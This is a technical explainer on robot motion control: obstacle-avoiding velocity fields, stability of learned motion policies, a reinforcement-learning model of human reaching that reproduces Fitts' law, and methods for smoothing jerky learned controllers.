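Suppose the robot starts at (−3, 0), directly opposite the target and on the exceptional line in the proof. Its velocity points straight at the pillar's centre, so it has no part along the surface to enlarge. The speed is 5.3 m/s at the start, 3.5 m/s at 1 m from the surface, 0.55 m/s at 10 cm and 0.06 m/s at 1 cm. The robot keeps slowing down and never reaches even the pillar.

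If the robot starts 1 mm to either side of the line, it passes the pillar on that side and reaches the target. Close to the pillar, the gap shrinks at a rate of about 6 per second while the sideways angle grows at about 10 per second, so the robot slides to one side before the gap closes. Solving the equations gives a smallest gap of about 7 mm. That satisfies the proof, but a real robot with a positioning error of 1 cm could hit the pillar.

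The engineer's choice of reference point can also determine which side the robot passes on. With the reference point at the pillar's centre, a robot starting at (−3, 0.4) is to the left of the dividing line and passes on the left. Moving the reference point to (0, 0.5), which is still inside the pillar, shifts the dividing line to y = 0.8 at x = −3. The same robot now passes on the right, although the objective and the guarantee are unchanged.

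An earlier version of the method required the programmer to choose a direction for any robot that had stopped at an obstacle's surface. *A Dynamical System Approach to Realtime Obstacle Avoidance* (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2012) pushes such a robot a small distance along the surface, in any direction the programmer chooses.

In three dimensions, the robot stays in the plane that contains its starting position, the target and the reference point. It may therefore go the long way round an elongated obstacle such as a human forearm. Huber and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the method does not search for the shortest path.

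### The tail effect

The factor $1 - 1/\Gamma$ slows motion away from an obstacle as much as motion towards it, so the obstacle keeps bending the robot's path after the robot has passed. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard call this the tail effect.

Suppose the robot has passed the pillar and is at (2, 0.5). The straight line to the target leads away from the pillar all the way, so there is nothing left to avoid. The plain velocity is (3, −0.5). The distance from the pillar's centre is $\sqrt{4.25} \approx 2.06$, so $1/\Gamma \approx 0.485$. Modulation then works as follows:

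- The part pointing away from the pillar is 2.79. Multiplying it by 0.515 leaves 1.44.
- The part along the surface is 1.21, directed back towards the axis behind the pillar. Multiplying it by 1.485 gives 1.80.
- Together they make a velocity of about (1.83, −1.40).

The robot now heads 37° below the horizontal instead of 9°. At $x = 3$, it is about 12 cm from the axis, compared with the 33 cm it would have been on the straight path. It then stays close to the axis all the way to the target.

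The strength of the effect depends on the formula for $\Gamma$. The figures above use the distance ratio that Zhou and colleagues chose for their navigation task. The simplest form of the formula in the 2019 paper squares the distance, which makes the obstacle's influence fade faster.

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard also give a remedy, which is to set the first factor to 1 whenever the robot is moving away from the obstacle. Their method splits the velocity slightly differently, but the two splits are identical for a round obstacle with a central reference point, so the remedy works in this example too.

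| Rule | Velocity at (2, 0.5) | Angle below the horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| No modulation | (3.00, −0.50) | 9° |
| Modulation, $\Gamma$ = distance | (1.83, −1.40) | 37° |
| Modulation, $\Gamma$ = distance squared | (2.43, −0.94) | 21° |
| $\Gamma$ = distance, with the remedy | (3.14, −1.07) | 19° |

The remedy removes most of the extra turn, but some remains because the second factor still enlarges the motion along the surface. Resetting that factor as well would make the velocity jump when the robot stops approaching the obstacle and starts to leave it.

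The tail effect is emergent, but the designers knew about it. Huber and colleagues mention that their system follows the border closely behind an obstacle and that heading straight for the target is an alternative. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard point out that the effect can be useful when sensors underestimate the size of an obstacle, because a robot that keeps curving round it is less likely to hit the part they missed.

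### Random obstacles in a square arena

Zhou and colleagues tested the modulated system on a point robot that crosses a square arena from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). For each run, the simulation placed 15 obstacle points at random in the middle of the arena and turned them into irregular blobs. Any blob that was not star-shaped had its hollows filled in, so the controller also avoided some free space.

As with the arm, the researchers compared random layouts with layouts chosen to make a measure small or large. Legibility here is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the target, so a robot that always heads straight for the target scores 1.

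| Measure | Random layouts | Selected layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the straight line | 0.256 | 0.084 (small) |
| Average jerk | 0.00184 | 0.00146 (small) |
| Legibility | 0.819 | 0.650 (small) |
| Clearance from obstacles | 0.309 | 0.229 (small), 0.611 (large) |

On random layouts, the dynamical system stayed closer to the straight line than the planner (0.470) or a network trained by imitation (0.378). But its average jerk was more than four times the planner's. A likely reason is that modulation slows and accelerates the robot around each obstacle, while the imitation network moves it the same distance at every step.

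Clearances were largest in layouts with a cluster of obstacles in the centre, which sent the robot far out to one side. They were smallest in layouts with clusters near the start and the target.

As expected, the straightest runs mostly had a clear corridor along the diagonal. But obstacles were slightly more common at the two ends of the corridor, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the tail effect. They say these obstacles act like anchors, because the robot curves back to the diagonal behind them.

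This explanation fits the start of the corridor better than the end. Modulation pushes the robot off the diagonal before an obstacle and draws it back only afterwards, so an obstacle close to the target leaves the robot little distance to return. A simpler possibility is that the 15 points have to be placed somewhere, and an obstacle near either end disturbs only a short stretch of the path. Repeating the search with the 2012 remedy switched on would separate the two explanations. If the excess of obstacles at the ends remained, the tail effect could not be the main cause.

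### Velocity fields learned from demonstrations

Engineers can also obtain a velocity field by regression, which means fitting a function to the positions and velocities in recorded demonstrations. The recordings constrain the fit only in the regions they cover. Elsewhere the fitted velocity may happen to be zero at some point, and a robot that reaches such a point will stop.

Suppose a hand moves along a line towards a target at 0. A demonstration shows it approaching at 0.8 m/s when it is 2 m away and at 1 m/s when it is 1 m away. The quadratic velocity function $f(x) = -1.6x + 0.6x^2$ fits both measurements exactly and is zero at the target, but it is also zero at $x \approx 2.67$. A robot placed there does not move, and a robot placed at 3 m moves away from the target. A more flexible curve can cross zero again at a false attractor, a point other than the target that attracts the robot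 from both sides.

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published a method in 2011, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), that excludes these points. It represents the field as a blend of linear rules,

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_k h_k(\mathbf{x})\, A_k(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^*),$$

where the weights $h_k$ are positive and add up to 1. Training may adjust the matrices $A_k$ only as long as each $A_k + A_k^\top$ is negative definite. This condition means that every rule in the blend brings the robot closer to the target, so the blend does too. The distance to the target shrinks at every moment, and the velocity can be zero only at the target.

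A robot controlled by SEDS can't follow any demonstration in which its distance from the target grows for a while. Consider a capital N written in a square with sides of 1, finishing at the top right corner. At the start of the diagonal stroke, the pen is 1 unit from the finish. Halfway down it is 0.71 away, and at the bottom it is 1 away again. A SEDS model of the pen's position has to distort the second half of the stroke, however many examples it receives. The same problem arises when a hand must back out of a box to reach something behind the box.

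Later methods loosen this restriction. *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (Hu, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and describes three main ways to guarantee stability. The first, which includes SEDS, relies on a quantity that must always decrease, though it need not be the plain distance. The second bends space so that a complicated motion becomes a simple one. The third is contraction, which makes neighbouring trajectories converge.

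Contraction constrains the route as well as the endpoint, because a robot pushed off its path returns to it. *Conditional NCDS with Riemannian Implicit Safe Regions* gives this as a reason to prefer contraction for tasks in which the robot must follow a desired trajectory, where stability at a single point is insufficient. *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (2024) applies the modulation matrix to a learned field to avoid obstacles and keeps the contraction guarantee.

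Another approach fixes the endpoint in advance and learns the path to it from recordings. *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2013) starts with a damped spring that pulls each coordinate $y$ towards its goal $g$, and adds a learned force that fades to zero as the movement ends. Because the force fades, $y$ always converges to $g$, whatever the recordings contain.

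In the basic version, the learned force is proportional to $g - y_0$, the difference between the goal and the starting value, so the motion keeps its shape when the goal moves. This scaling can distort the route even though the motion still converges to the goal. Suppose a demonstration lifts the hand 10 cm over a box and sets it down 1 cm higher than it started. If the new goal is 2 cm above the starting height, the formula doubles the lift to 20 cm. If the new goal is 1 cm below the starting height, it turns the motion upside down and sends the hand 10 cm below where it started, perhaps into the table.

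### A learned field without a convergence proof

Some recent work gives up the guarantee. In *ODE Policy*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed formulas and stability constraints limit each system to a few motions. Their network can represent any velocity field and also takes camera images as input. The field describes how the command to the robot changes over time, so each command continues from the one before.

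During training, the method follows the field for a short stretch, typically eight control steps, and penalises the squared distance from the demonstrated commands. It sometimes shifts the starting point and requires the resulting error to shrink by a constant factor at each step. If the factor were one half, an 8 mm error would have to shrink to 4 mm, then 2 mm, then 1 mm. This trains the field to lead back to the demonstrations, but there is no guarantee farther from them, where false resting points are possible again.

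The policy still works well in tests. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 79.2% of attempts after one pass through the training data and in 93.8% after a hundred. Without the shifted starting points, success after one pass fell by about 21 percentage points, but the difference was gone by the twentieth pass. These results measure how often the policy converged in the tests, and it could converge less often in situations unlike them.

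Learning the field also leaves the route undecided. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a plain fitted field averages their velocities and points straight at the obstacle. Jia and colleagues therefore add a small network that draws a random push at the start of each stretch and biases the field towards one of the demonstrated routes.

One test used a simulated arena with four gaps in a wall and 50 demonstrations through each. The policy used all four gaps from the first pass through the data. A flow-matching policy used them less evenly at first, but the two were about equally balanced by the twentieth pass. In another test, a real two-armed robot had to put an apple in a drawer, and the demonstrations used each arm equally often. The policy chose the left arm in 8 of 20 trials and the right in 12, a difference well within chance for an even split.

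From a given starting position, the modulated system always passes a pillar on the same side, and an engineer can calculate which side from the reference point. With this policy, the demonstrations determine which routes are available, and a random draw picks one during the run. Repeated runs from the same starting position can therefore take different routes, even though the network's weights are the same.

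## A simulated human arm rewarded only for reaching quickly

When people reach for something, the hand usually speeds up and slows down smoothly. Some models of human movement make smoothness the objective, so their smooth reaching is intentional. In models whose objective covers only accuracy or time, any smoothness is emergent. Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2021) trained a controller of this second kind in *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*. Their simulated arm learned to reach smoothly even though it was only penalized for the time it took to reach a target. They attribute the smoothness to this time pressure combined with random errors in the commands to the muscles.

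### Smoothness as the objective

Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, modelled arm movements in a plane as the ones that minimise the squared jerk of the hand, added up over the whole movement. Along one dimension, for a movement that lasts $T$ seconds, the cost is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \dddot{x}(t)^2\,dt.$$

Duarte, in *The minimum jerk hypothesis*, points out that the cost function applies to the hand's position in the room, not to the joint angles. The hand's smoothness is therefore intentional in this model, but the elbow's is not.

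A path can minimise this integral only if its sixth derivative is zero throughout, which makes it a polynomial of at most fifth order. Such a polynomial has six coefficients. The starting and final positions, together with zero velocity and zero acceleration at both ends, give the six conditions needed to determine them. For a movement over a distance $D$, the result is

$$x(t) = D\left(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5\right), \qquad s = t/T.$$

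The speed is the derivative of this,

$$v(t) = \frac{30D}{T}\,s^2(1-s)^2,$$

which is a symmetric bell-shaped curve. It starts at zero, peaks halfway at 1.875 times the average speed, and returns to zero. Shadmehr and Wise, in their supplement to *Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing*, plot a movement of 10 cm in half a second. Its average speed is 20 cm/s and its peak is 37.5 cm/s.

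### Smoothness from noisy commands

In 1998, Harris and Wolpert questioned why the nervous system would minimise jerk. According to Fischer and colleagues, Harris and Wolpert saw no clear benefit in doing so and doubted that the brain could compute jerk and add it up during a movement. They proposed that, for a given duration, the brain instead chooses the movement whose end point varies least between attempts.

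Their theory depends on signal-dependent noise, meaning random errors in muscle commands, with a standard deviation proportional to the size of the command. The objective does not include jerk, but the most accurate movements of their simulated arm still had a bell-shaped speed curve. The curve hardly changed when they halved or doubled the arm's inertia. Todorov also links smooth trajectories and the trade-off between speed and accuracy to this kind of noise.

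### The fastest and the smoothest way to move one metre

Suppose a hand has to move 1 m and stop, and its acceleration cannot exceed 1 m/s². The fastest motion accelerates fully for 1 s and then brakes fully for 1 s. It takes 2 s, and halfway through, the acceleration jumps from +1 to −1 m/s². A minimum-jerk motion that covers a distance $D$ in time $T$ has a peak acceleration of about $5.77\,D/T^2$, so under the same limit the 1 m movement takes $\sqrt{5.77} \approx 2.4$ s.

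To see what noise does to these motions, take the command to be the acceleration $a(t)$ itself. Every 10 ms, add an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10.3% of the command, the figure that Fischer and colleagues used. Each error changes the hand's velocity slightly, and the hand then drifts for the rest of the movement. Without corrections on the way, the variance of the final position is

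$$\sigma^2 = k^2\,\Delta t\int_0^T a(t)^2\,(T-t)^2\,dt,$$

with $k = 0.103$ and $\Delta t = 0.01$ s.

| Motion over 1 m | Duration | Peak acceleration | Peak speed | Standard deviation of final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.0 s | 1.00 m/s² | 1.00 m/s | 1.68 cm |
| Minimum jerk | 2.4 s | 1.00 m/s² | 0.78 m/s | 1.59 cm |
| Abrupt switch at lower acceleration | 2.4 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.83 m/s | 1.53 cm |

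The fastest motion accelerates and brakes at full strength, so the command, and therefore the noise, is at its maximum throughout. This motion hits a target 10 cm wide more than 99% of the time but a target 2 cm wide only about 45% of the time, and each miss adds time for a correction. A gentler motion can therefore be quicker on average when the target is small.

But the third row shows that an abrupt switch spread over 2.4 s is slightly more accurate than the minimum-jerk motion of the same duration. In an arm that responds to commands instantly, noise is therefore a reason to move more slowly, but not to replace the abrupt switch with a smoother motion.

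Muscles do not obey instantly, and this delay makes the jump expensive. Fischer and colleagues describe the lag with the equation

$$t_e t_a\,\ddot{\sigma} + (t_e + t_a)\,\dot{\sigma} + \sigma = c,$$

where $c$ is the command, $\sigma$ the resulting muscle activation, and $t_e$ and $t_a$ are time constants of 30 and 40 ms. Harris and Wolpert used the same two time constants for their arm. Suppose a command of 1 eventually produces an acceleration of 1 m/s², and the acceleration has to fall steadily from +1 to −1 within 50 ms. The activation then changes at a rate of −40 per second, and $0.07 \times 40 = 2.8$. By the end of the switch, the command has to be $-1 - 2.8 = -3.8$, even without the extra bursts needed to start and stop the change. Its noise is nearly four times as large as in steady braking. The command for the minimum-jerk motion hardly exceeds 1 at any point.

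Smoothness in Harris and Wolpert's theory therefore depends on two properties of the body, the noise and the lag.

### Training the arm

Fischer and colleagues tested whether the theory holds for a realistic skeleton. Their model includes the shoulder blade, collarbone, arm and hand, with masses and joint axes taken from measurements of human bodies. It has seven actuated degrees of freedom: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one in the forearm and two at the wrist. For simplicity, each is driven by a single motor-like actuator instead of separate muscles. They set the maximum torque of each actuator from recordings of one person doing a pointing task in virtual reality.

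Every 10 ms, a policy sends seven commands between −1 and 1. The simulation then adds noise to each:

$$c = (1 + \eta)\,a + \epsilon.$$

Here $a$ is the policy's command, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random numbers with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 0.103 and 0.185, respectively. The $\eta$ term produces signal-dependent noise, and the $\epsilon$ term produces constant noise, which is present even when the command is zero. Both are part of the simulated arm and are separate from the exploratory noise that a learning algorithm adds during training.

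The researchers used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor takes in 48 numbers, including the joint angles, the position of the fingertip, and the position and radius of the target. For each command, it outputs the average and standard deviation of a distribution, from which the command is drawn at random during training. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action, and the algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic gives high estimates.

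The reward is −1 for every 10 ms until the arm reaches the target, so a reach that takes 0.6 s earns −60. The reward does not depend on jerk, effort or the shape of the path. Getting closer to the target earns nothing extra, which makes learning difficult because good and bad movements earn the same reward until the policy has reached a target at least once.

Fischer and colleagues solved this by starting with targets 60 cm wide, which even random movements often hit. Every 10,000 training steps, they tested the policy on 30 reaches. If it succeeded in more than 90%, they made the targets 1 cm narrower, and if it succeeded in fewer than 70%, they made them 1 cm wider. One reach in ten used a random width, so that the policy would still be able to reach large targets. The width fell below 2 cm after 1.2 million steps, which amount to about 3 hours and 20 minutes of simulated movement and took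 about four hours to compute.

### Fitts' law

The researchers then tested the policy on a standard pointing task with 13 targets in a circle. The fingertip had to get inside each target within 1.5 s and stay there for 100 ms. They ran 50 movements for each combination of direction and task condition, and all 6,500 succeeded.

They used this task to check for Fitts' law, an empirical rule about how long people take to point at things:

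$$MT = a + b\log_2\left(\frac{D}{W} + 1\right).$$

$MT$ is the movement time, $D$ the distance to the target, $W$ its width, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty. For a reach of 35 cm, targets 11.7 cm, 5 cm and 2.3 cm wide have indices of 2, 3 and 4. According to the law, movement time increases by the same amount from each of these targets to the next.

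A straight line accounted for 99.86% of the variation in the arm's median movement times ($R^2$ = 0.9986). This is strong evidence that the typical movement time follows the law, but fitting medians hides the differences between individual movements. The easiest movements, with an index of 1, varied a great deal and produced the most outliers.

Nearly all movements had a bell-shaped speed curve. For small targets, the fingertip first moved quickly close to the target and then made a long series of corrections, so these reaches were less symmetric than a minimum-jerk motion. Fischer and colleagues judged smoothness from plots of position, speed and acceleration. They did not report average jerk, which would have allowed a direct comparison with a controller trained to minimise it.

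### The two-thirds power law

People slow down in tight curves when they draw. The two-thirds power law describes this as

$$v = k\rho^{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx \tfrac{2}{3},$$

where $v$ is the speed of the hand and $\rho$ the radius of the curve at that point. Speed then grows with the cube root of the radius, so the hand moves twice as fast where the radius is eight times as large.

Fischer and colleagues trained the policy only to reach single targets, then had it trace an ellipse 15 cm wide and 6 cm high for 60 s by following a series of points. The fitted value of $\beta$ was 0.65, close to two thirds, but $R^2$ was only 0.71. The arm also flattened the lower right part of the ellipse.

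An ellipse can obey this law for reasons that have nothing to do with noise. Suppose the hand moves sideways and up and down in two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$x = 7.5\cos\omega t, \qquad y = 3\sin\omega t.$$

This traces an ellipse of the same size. The hand moves at $7.5\omega$ where the curve is flattest, with a radius of 18.75 cm, and at $3\omega$ at the two sharp ends, with a radius of 1.2 cm. The ratio of the speeds is 2.5, which is exactly the cube root of the ratio of the radii. The law also holds exactly everywhere else on the ellipse. Lagging muscles filter out abrupt changes, and any such filter tends to turn a repeated movement into something close to sine waves. Richardson and Flash, writing with humanoid robots in mind, relate the law to the minimum-jerk model, whose objective is smoothness.

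Schaal and Sternad, whose work Fischer and colleagues summarise, found that the fitted exponent deviated by 30–40% for large ellipses, and concluded that the law is a by-product of smooth movements in joint space. On this account, converting joint angles to hand positions distorts the relation between speed and curvature, and the distortion depends on the size and direction of the drawing. Fischer and colleagues tested one ellipse of moderate size, for which this account also predicts a good fit. Testing the same policy on larger ellipses would be more informative, because a realistic skeleton should then show the same deviations as people do.

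### Are time and noise enough?

Fischer and colleagues conclude that minimising time under the two kinds of noise is enough for their arm to reproduce both laws. The results partly support this, because the arm reproduced both laws with no other term in the reward. But the researchers report no run without noise, so the experiment does not show how much the noise contributed. Several other parts of the set-up could also produce smooth reaches.

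Muscle lag is one source of the smoothness. If the policy switches a command from 1 to −1 in a single step, the activation takes about 60 ms to fall to zero and about 140 ms to complete 90% of the change. The torque therefore changes gradually however abruptly the policy acts, and some of the smoothness would presumably remain without any noise.

The noise is also less signal-dependent than in the theory. Its standard deviation is 0.185 at a command of zero. At full command, the two sources together give $\sqrt{0.103^2 + 0.185^2} \approx 0.212$, which is only 14% higher. The constant part of the noise makes small targets difficult to hit, which could help to produce Fitts' law, but it does not favour gentle commands. If anything, it favours fast movements, because errors have less time to build up.

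The condition for completing a reach also matters. If touching the target were enough, the policy would gain little by braking. If the fingertip has to stay inside the target for 100 ms, it can cross a 2 cm target at an average of no more than 20 cm/s, so the policy has to brake, and brake more for smaller targets. The paper's results section describes the 100 ms requirement as absent from training, but its methods section includes it in the rule for ending a training episode. If the methods section is correct, the training setup comes close to specifying part of the slowdown near small targets.

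The training schedule also affected how the arm moved. When Fischer and colleagues used fixed schedules that shrank the targets too quickly, the arm moved unnaturally, did not go straight to the target, and often never reached it. The reward was the same, so time and noise do not guarantee natural reaching under every schedule. These failures are weak evidence against the theory, though, because it concerns policies that have found the fastest way to reach their targets, and a policy that misses its targets has not done so.

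During training, soft actor-critic also rewards varied actions, so the objective differs slightly from speed alone. The researchers used only the policy's most probable action in their tests, but this extra reward could still have favoured movements that succeed when the commands vary, much as motor noise does.

Training four versions of the arm, with noise and lag, noise only, lag only, and neither, would separate the two main explanations. If reaches stayed equally smooth with lag only, the noise would not be needed for smoothness, although it might still be needed for Fitts' law. If they became smooth only with both, that would support Harris and Wolpert's explanation. At about four hours per run, five seeds for each version would take roughly 80 hours of computing. The answer also matters for robots, because motors that follow commands precisely and almost at once have neither the noise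 nor the lag, and learned robot controllers are often jerky.

The skeleton that Fischer and colleagues adapted originally had 31 muscles, which they replaced with simplified actuators because simulating the muscles would have made training too slow. A real muscle can pull but not push, its strength changes with its length, and many muscles cross more than one joint. The researchers leave for future work whether the two laws also emerge in models with realistic muscles.

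Simpler arms with muscles give some reason to expect smooth reaches. *A biologically inspired neural network controller for ballistic arm movements* describes a learned controller for a two-joint arm with three pairs of muscles. The controller also produced bell-shaped speed curves similar to those of people. In *Hindsight Experience Replay Improves Reinforcement Learning*, Crowder, Abreu and Kirsch (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a planar arm with two degrees of freedom and six actuators. They wanted to restore movement in paralysed arms through electrical stimulation, so the controller needed to produce the intended movements. Reinforcement learning can thus control muscles directly, at least in a small model, but a test of Harris and Wolpert's explanation would also have to vary the noise.

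## Jerky motion in controllers trained by reinforcement

Most robot motors lack the lag of human muscles, and a policy trained only on a task reward often makes a real robot tremble. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train policies to move a Franka arm's hand to a target and keep it there for a second. In simulation, the hand stayed within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of attempts on average. On the real arm, the policy that had done best in simulation succeeded on only one of 36 targets because the hand kept swinging back and forth.

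The reward did not include smoothness, so the trembling was emergent. It can occur because switching between the largest commands in opposite directions earns the most reward, or because the network responds sharply to small changes in its input, including sensor noise.

### Commands at the limit

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used optimal control theory to explain why learned policies so often choose the largest command available. Suppose a motor accepts commands $a$ between −1 and 1, and the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor torque does. At each moment, the best command maximises

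$$q\,a - c(a),$$

where $q$ is the future reward gained per unit of command and $c(a)$ is a cost that the reward attaches to the command itself.

If there is no penalty on commands, this expression is linear in $a$, so its maximum is at one of the limits. The best command is 1 if $q$ is positive and −1 if $q$ is negative, however small $q$ is. Engineers call this bang-bang control. The fastest reach, for example, accelerates fully and then brakes fully. If the penalty is $a^2$, the best command is $q/2$ up to the limit, so a small $q$ gives a small command.

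Seyde and colleagues also trained policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum command for each motor. On most of their simulated tasks, which included walking and running, these policies did about as well as ordinary ones. The ordinary policies often chose commands near the limits too. One likely reason is that a robot's inertia smooths abrupt commands, so abrupt and gentle policies earn nearly the same reward.

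A bang-bang solution does not have to cause trembling, because the command switches direction only once in the fastest reach. Trembling starts if the controller keeps using large commands near the target. Suppose the hand is 0.3 units short of the target and every command moves it exactly 1 unit, forwards or backwards. The hand overshoots by 0.7, returns to 0.3 short, and repeats this forever.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues found similar behaviour in a problem whose best solution is smooth (*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The command was added to the position, without noise or inertia, so the ideal command was the remaining distance. Their trained policies still came close to switching between just two command values, and they oscillated around the target. Since the best solution is smooth, this behaviour must come from what the policies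 learned.

### Steep networks and noisy sensors

The Jacobian $J$ of a policy lists how much each command changes per unit of change in each input. Ahn and colleagues use it to split the rate of change of the command into two parts:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = J\,\frac{ds}{dt} + J\,\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}.$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the robot and $\epsilon$ is the sensor error. The first part remains even with perfect sensors. As the robot moves, its readings change, and a steep network turns a small change into a large correction, which changes the readings again. The second part is sensor noise multiplied by the steepness of the network.

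Suppose a joint sensor has noise of 0.002 rad, and the network's command changes by 10 times as much as its input. The command then flickers by 0.02 rad a step, even if the arm is at rest. If commands are limited to 0.05 rad a step, as they seem to have been for the network at the divided table, the flicker is 40% of the largest possible command. If seven joint sensors have independent noise of this size and each affects the command equally strongly, the typical flicker is $\sqrt{7} \times 0.02 \approx 0.053$ rad, which exceeds the limit. If the command changed only as much as the input, one noisy sensor would cause a flicker of only 4% of the limit.

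It is less clear why training produces steep networks. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) attributes this to exploration: random variation in the commands sometimes earns a high reward, and training then fits the network to these jittery signals. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) attributes it to errors in the estimates of future reward, which can drive a policy towards extreme commands. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests its explanation by changing only the suspected cause.

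The choice of algorithm matters too. Mysore and colleagues measured smoothness with a score based on the frequencies in the command signal:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i.$$

$M_i$ is the strength of the component with frequency $f_i$, and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Lower scores mean smoother commands. The score is computed from the commands, not the hand's motion, so it does not measure jerk. Scores from different tasks are not comparable.

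On a simulated pendulum, the algorithms soft actor-critic (SAC) and DDPG had smoothness scores of 0.009 and 0.048, averaged over 11 training runs each. Their average returns (the total reward in a run) were similar, at −140 and −146. The task and reward were the same, so the fivefold difference in smoothness is a case of inductive bias.

### Ways to specify smoothness

Engineers can add a smoothness term to the reward or the training loss, or build smoothness into the controller. In the table, $\pi(s)$ is the policy's command in state $s$.

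| Remedy | Formula | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | $-w\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$, added to the reward | Tuning for each task |
| Temporal penalty | $\lambda_T\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$, added to the loss | Slower responses if too strong |
| Spatial penalty | $\lambda_S\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar{s}_t)\rVert^2$, with $\bar{s}_t$ drawn at random near $s_t$ | Extra computation and a less flexible policy |
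| Jacobian penalty | $w\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, added to the loss | Training steps about 1.5 times slower |
| Filter | $c_t=(1-\alpha)c_{t-1}+\alpha a_t$, applied to the commands | Delay |
| Bounded network | $\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert\le K\lVert s-s'\rVert$ for all inputs | A less flexible policy, sometimes slower to run |

The reward penalty and the temporal penalty have almost the same formula, but the policy learns the effect of the reward penalty by trial and error. The temporal penalty is part of the loss, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight in the network affects the difference between commands.

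Penalties in the reward can also discourage exploration. Seyde and colleagues tested a penalty on the size of commands in tasks where rewards were rare. Ordinary policies learned to keep their commands small instead of searching for the reward, and ended with a return of zero.

A spatial penalty compares the command at a real state with the command at an imagined state nearby. Mysore and colleagues combined it with a temporal penalty in CAPS, a method they presented in a 2021 conference paper. They used the plain distance between commands, while later papers usually square it. If each input has a small independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change in the command is $\sigma^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries in $J$. A squared spatial penalty therefore uses sampling to estimate the quantity that the Jacobian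 penalty calculates exactly.

*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) leaves out the spatial penalty because the extra samples take time and its controller has to learn online.

A filter can be added without changing the training. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the filter in the table reduces independent flicker to a third, but it takes 11 steps to complete 90% of a genuine change in command. A network trained without the filter may also overcompensate for the delay. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy in their simple tracking problem, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control.

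*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) limits a policy's sensitivity by building it from a network in which no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. But a single bound for all situations also weakens the response where the robot needs to react sharply. *L2C2* (2022) therefore allows the sensitivity to vary across the state space.

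All these remedies apply to the commands. The hand's path usually becomes smoother too, but its smoothness remains emergent because none of the formulas includes it.

### An early test on a drone

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real four-rotor drone that had to follow a pilot's rotation commands. They compared it with a conventional hand-tuned controller and with the best policy from an earlier project, Neuroflight, whose reward included several terms intended to make control smooth. The figures for the three penalties are averages over ten training runs.

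| Controller | Tracking error (°/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost 80% larger. The researchers considered this error acceptable for flight. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the two rewards also differed. In a cleaner simulated comparison, the researchers rewarded only accurate tracking and trained policies with and without CAPS. The errors were similar, but the CAPS policies used less than 20% of the peak motor output.

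### Did the task require abrupt commands?

A network's jerky commands come from the function it has learned if limiting its sensitivity makes them smooth in a noise-free simulation and the policy still earns as much of the same task reward. The simulation has no sensor noise to cause the jerkiness, and the task does not require abrupt commands if the policy earns as much without them.

In one such comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 28 joints to imitate recorded motions. They measured the percentage of the command signal's energy above 10 Hz, which they consider unnatural for a human, and averaged each figure over three training runs.

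| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reward penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | Did not learn | 0.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

With an ordinary network and the same imitation reward, the Jacobian penalty cut the high-frequency share by about 75–85%. The policies still learned all three motions, so most of the jitter came from the learned function. But training took almost twice as many iterations, and each iteration was slower.

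To avoid this cost, Xie and colleagues designed a policy whose Jacobian is available without extra calculation. At each moment of the recorded motion, a network outputs a matrix $K_t$ and a vector $k_t$, and the command is

$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat{a}_t,$$

where $\hat{a}_t$ contains the recorded joint angles. $K_t$ depends on the recording but not on the robot's state, so it is itself the Jacobian. This policy learned fastest on all three motions.

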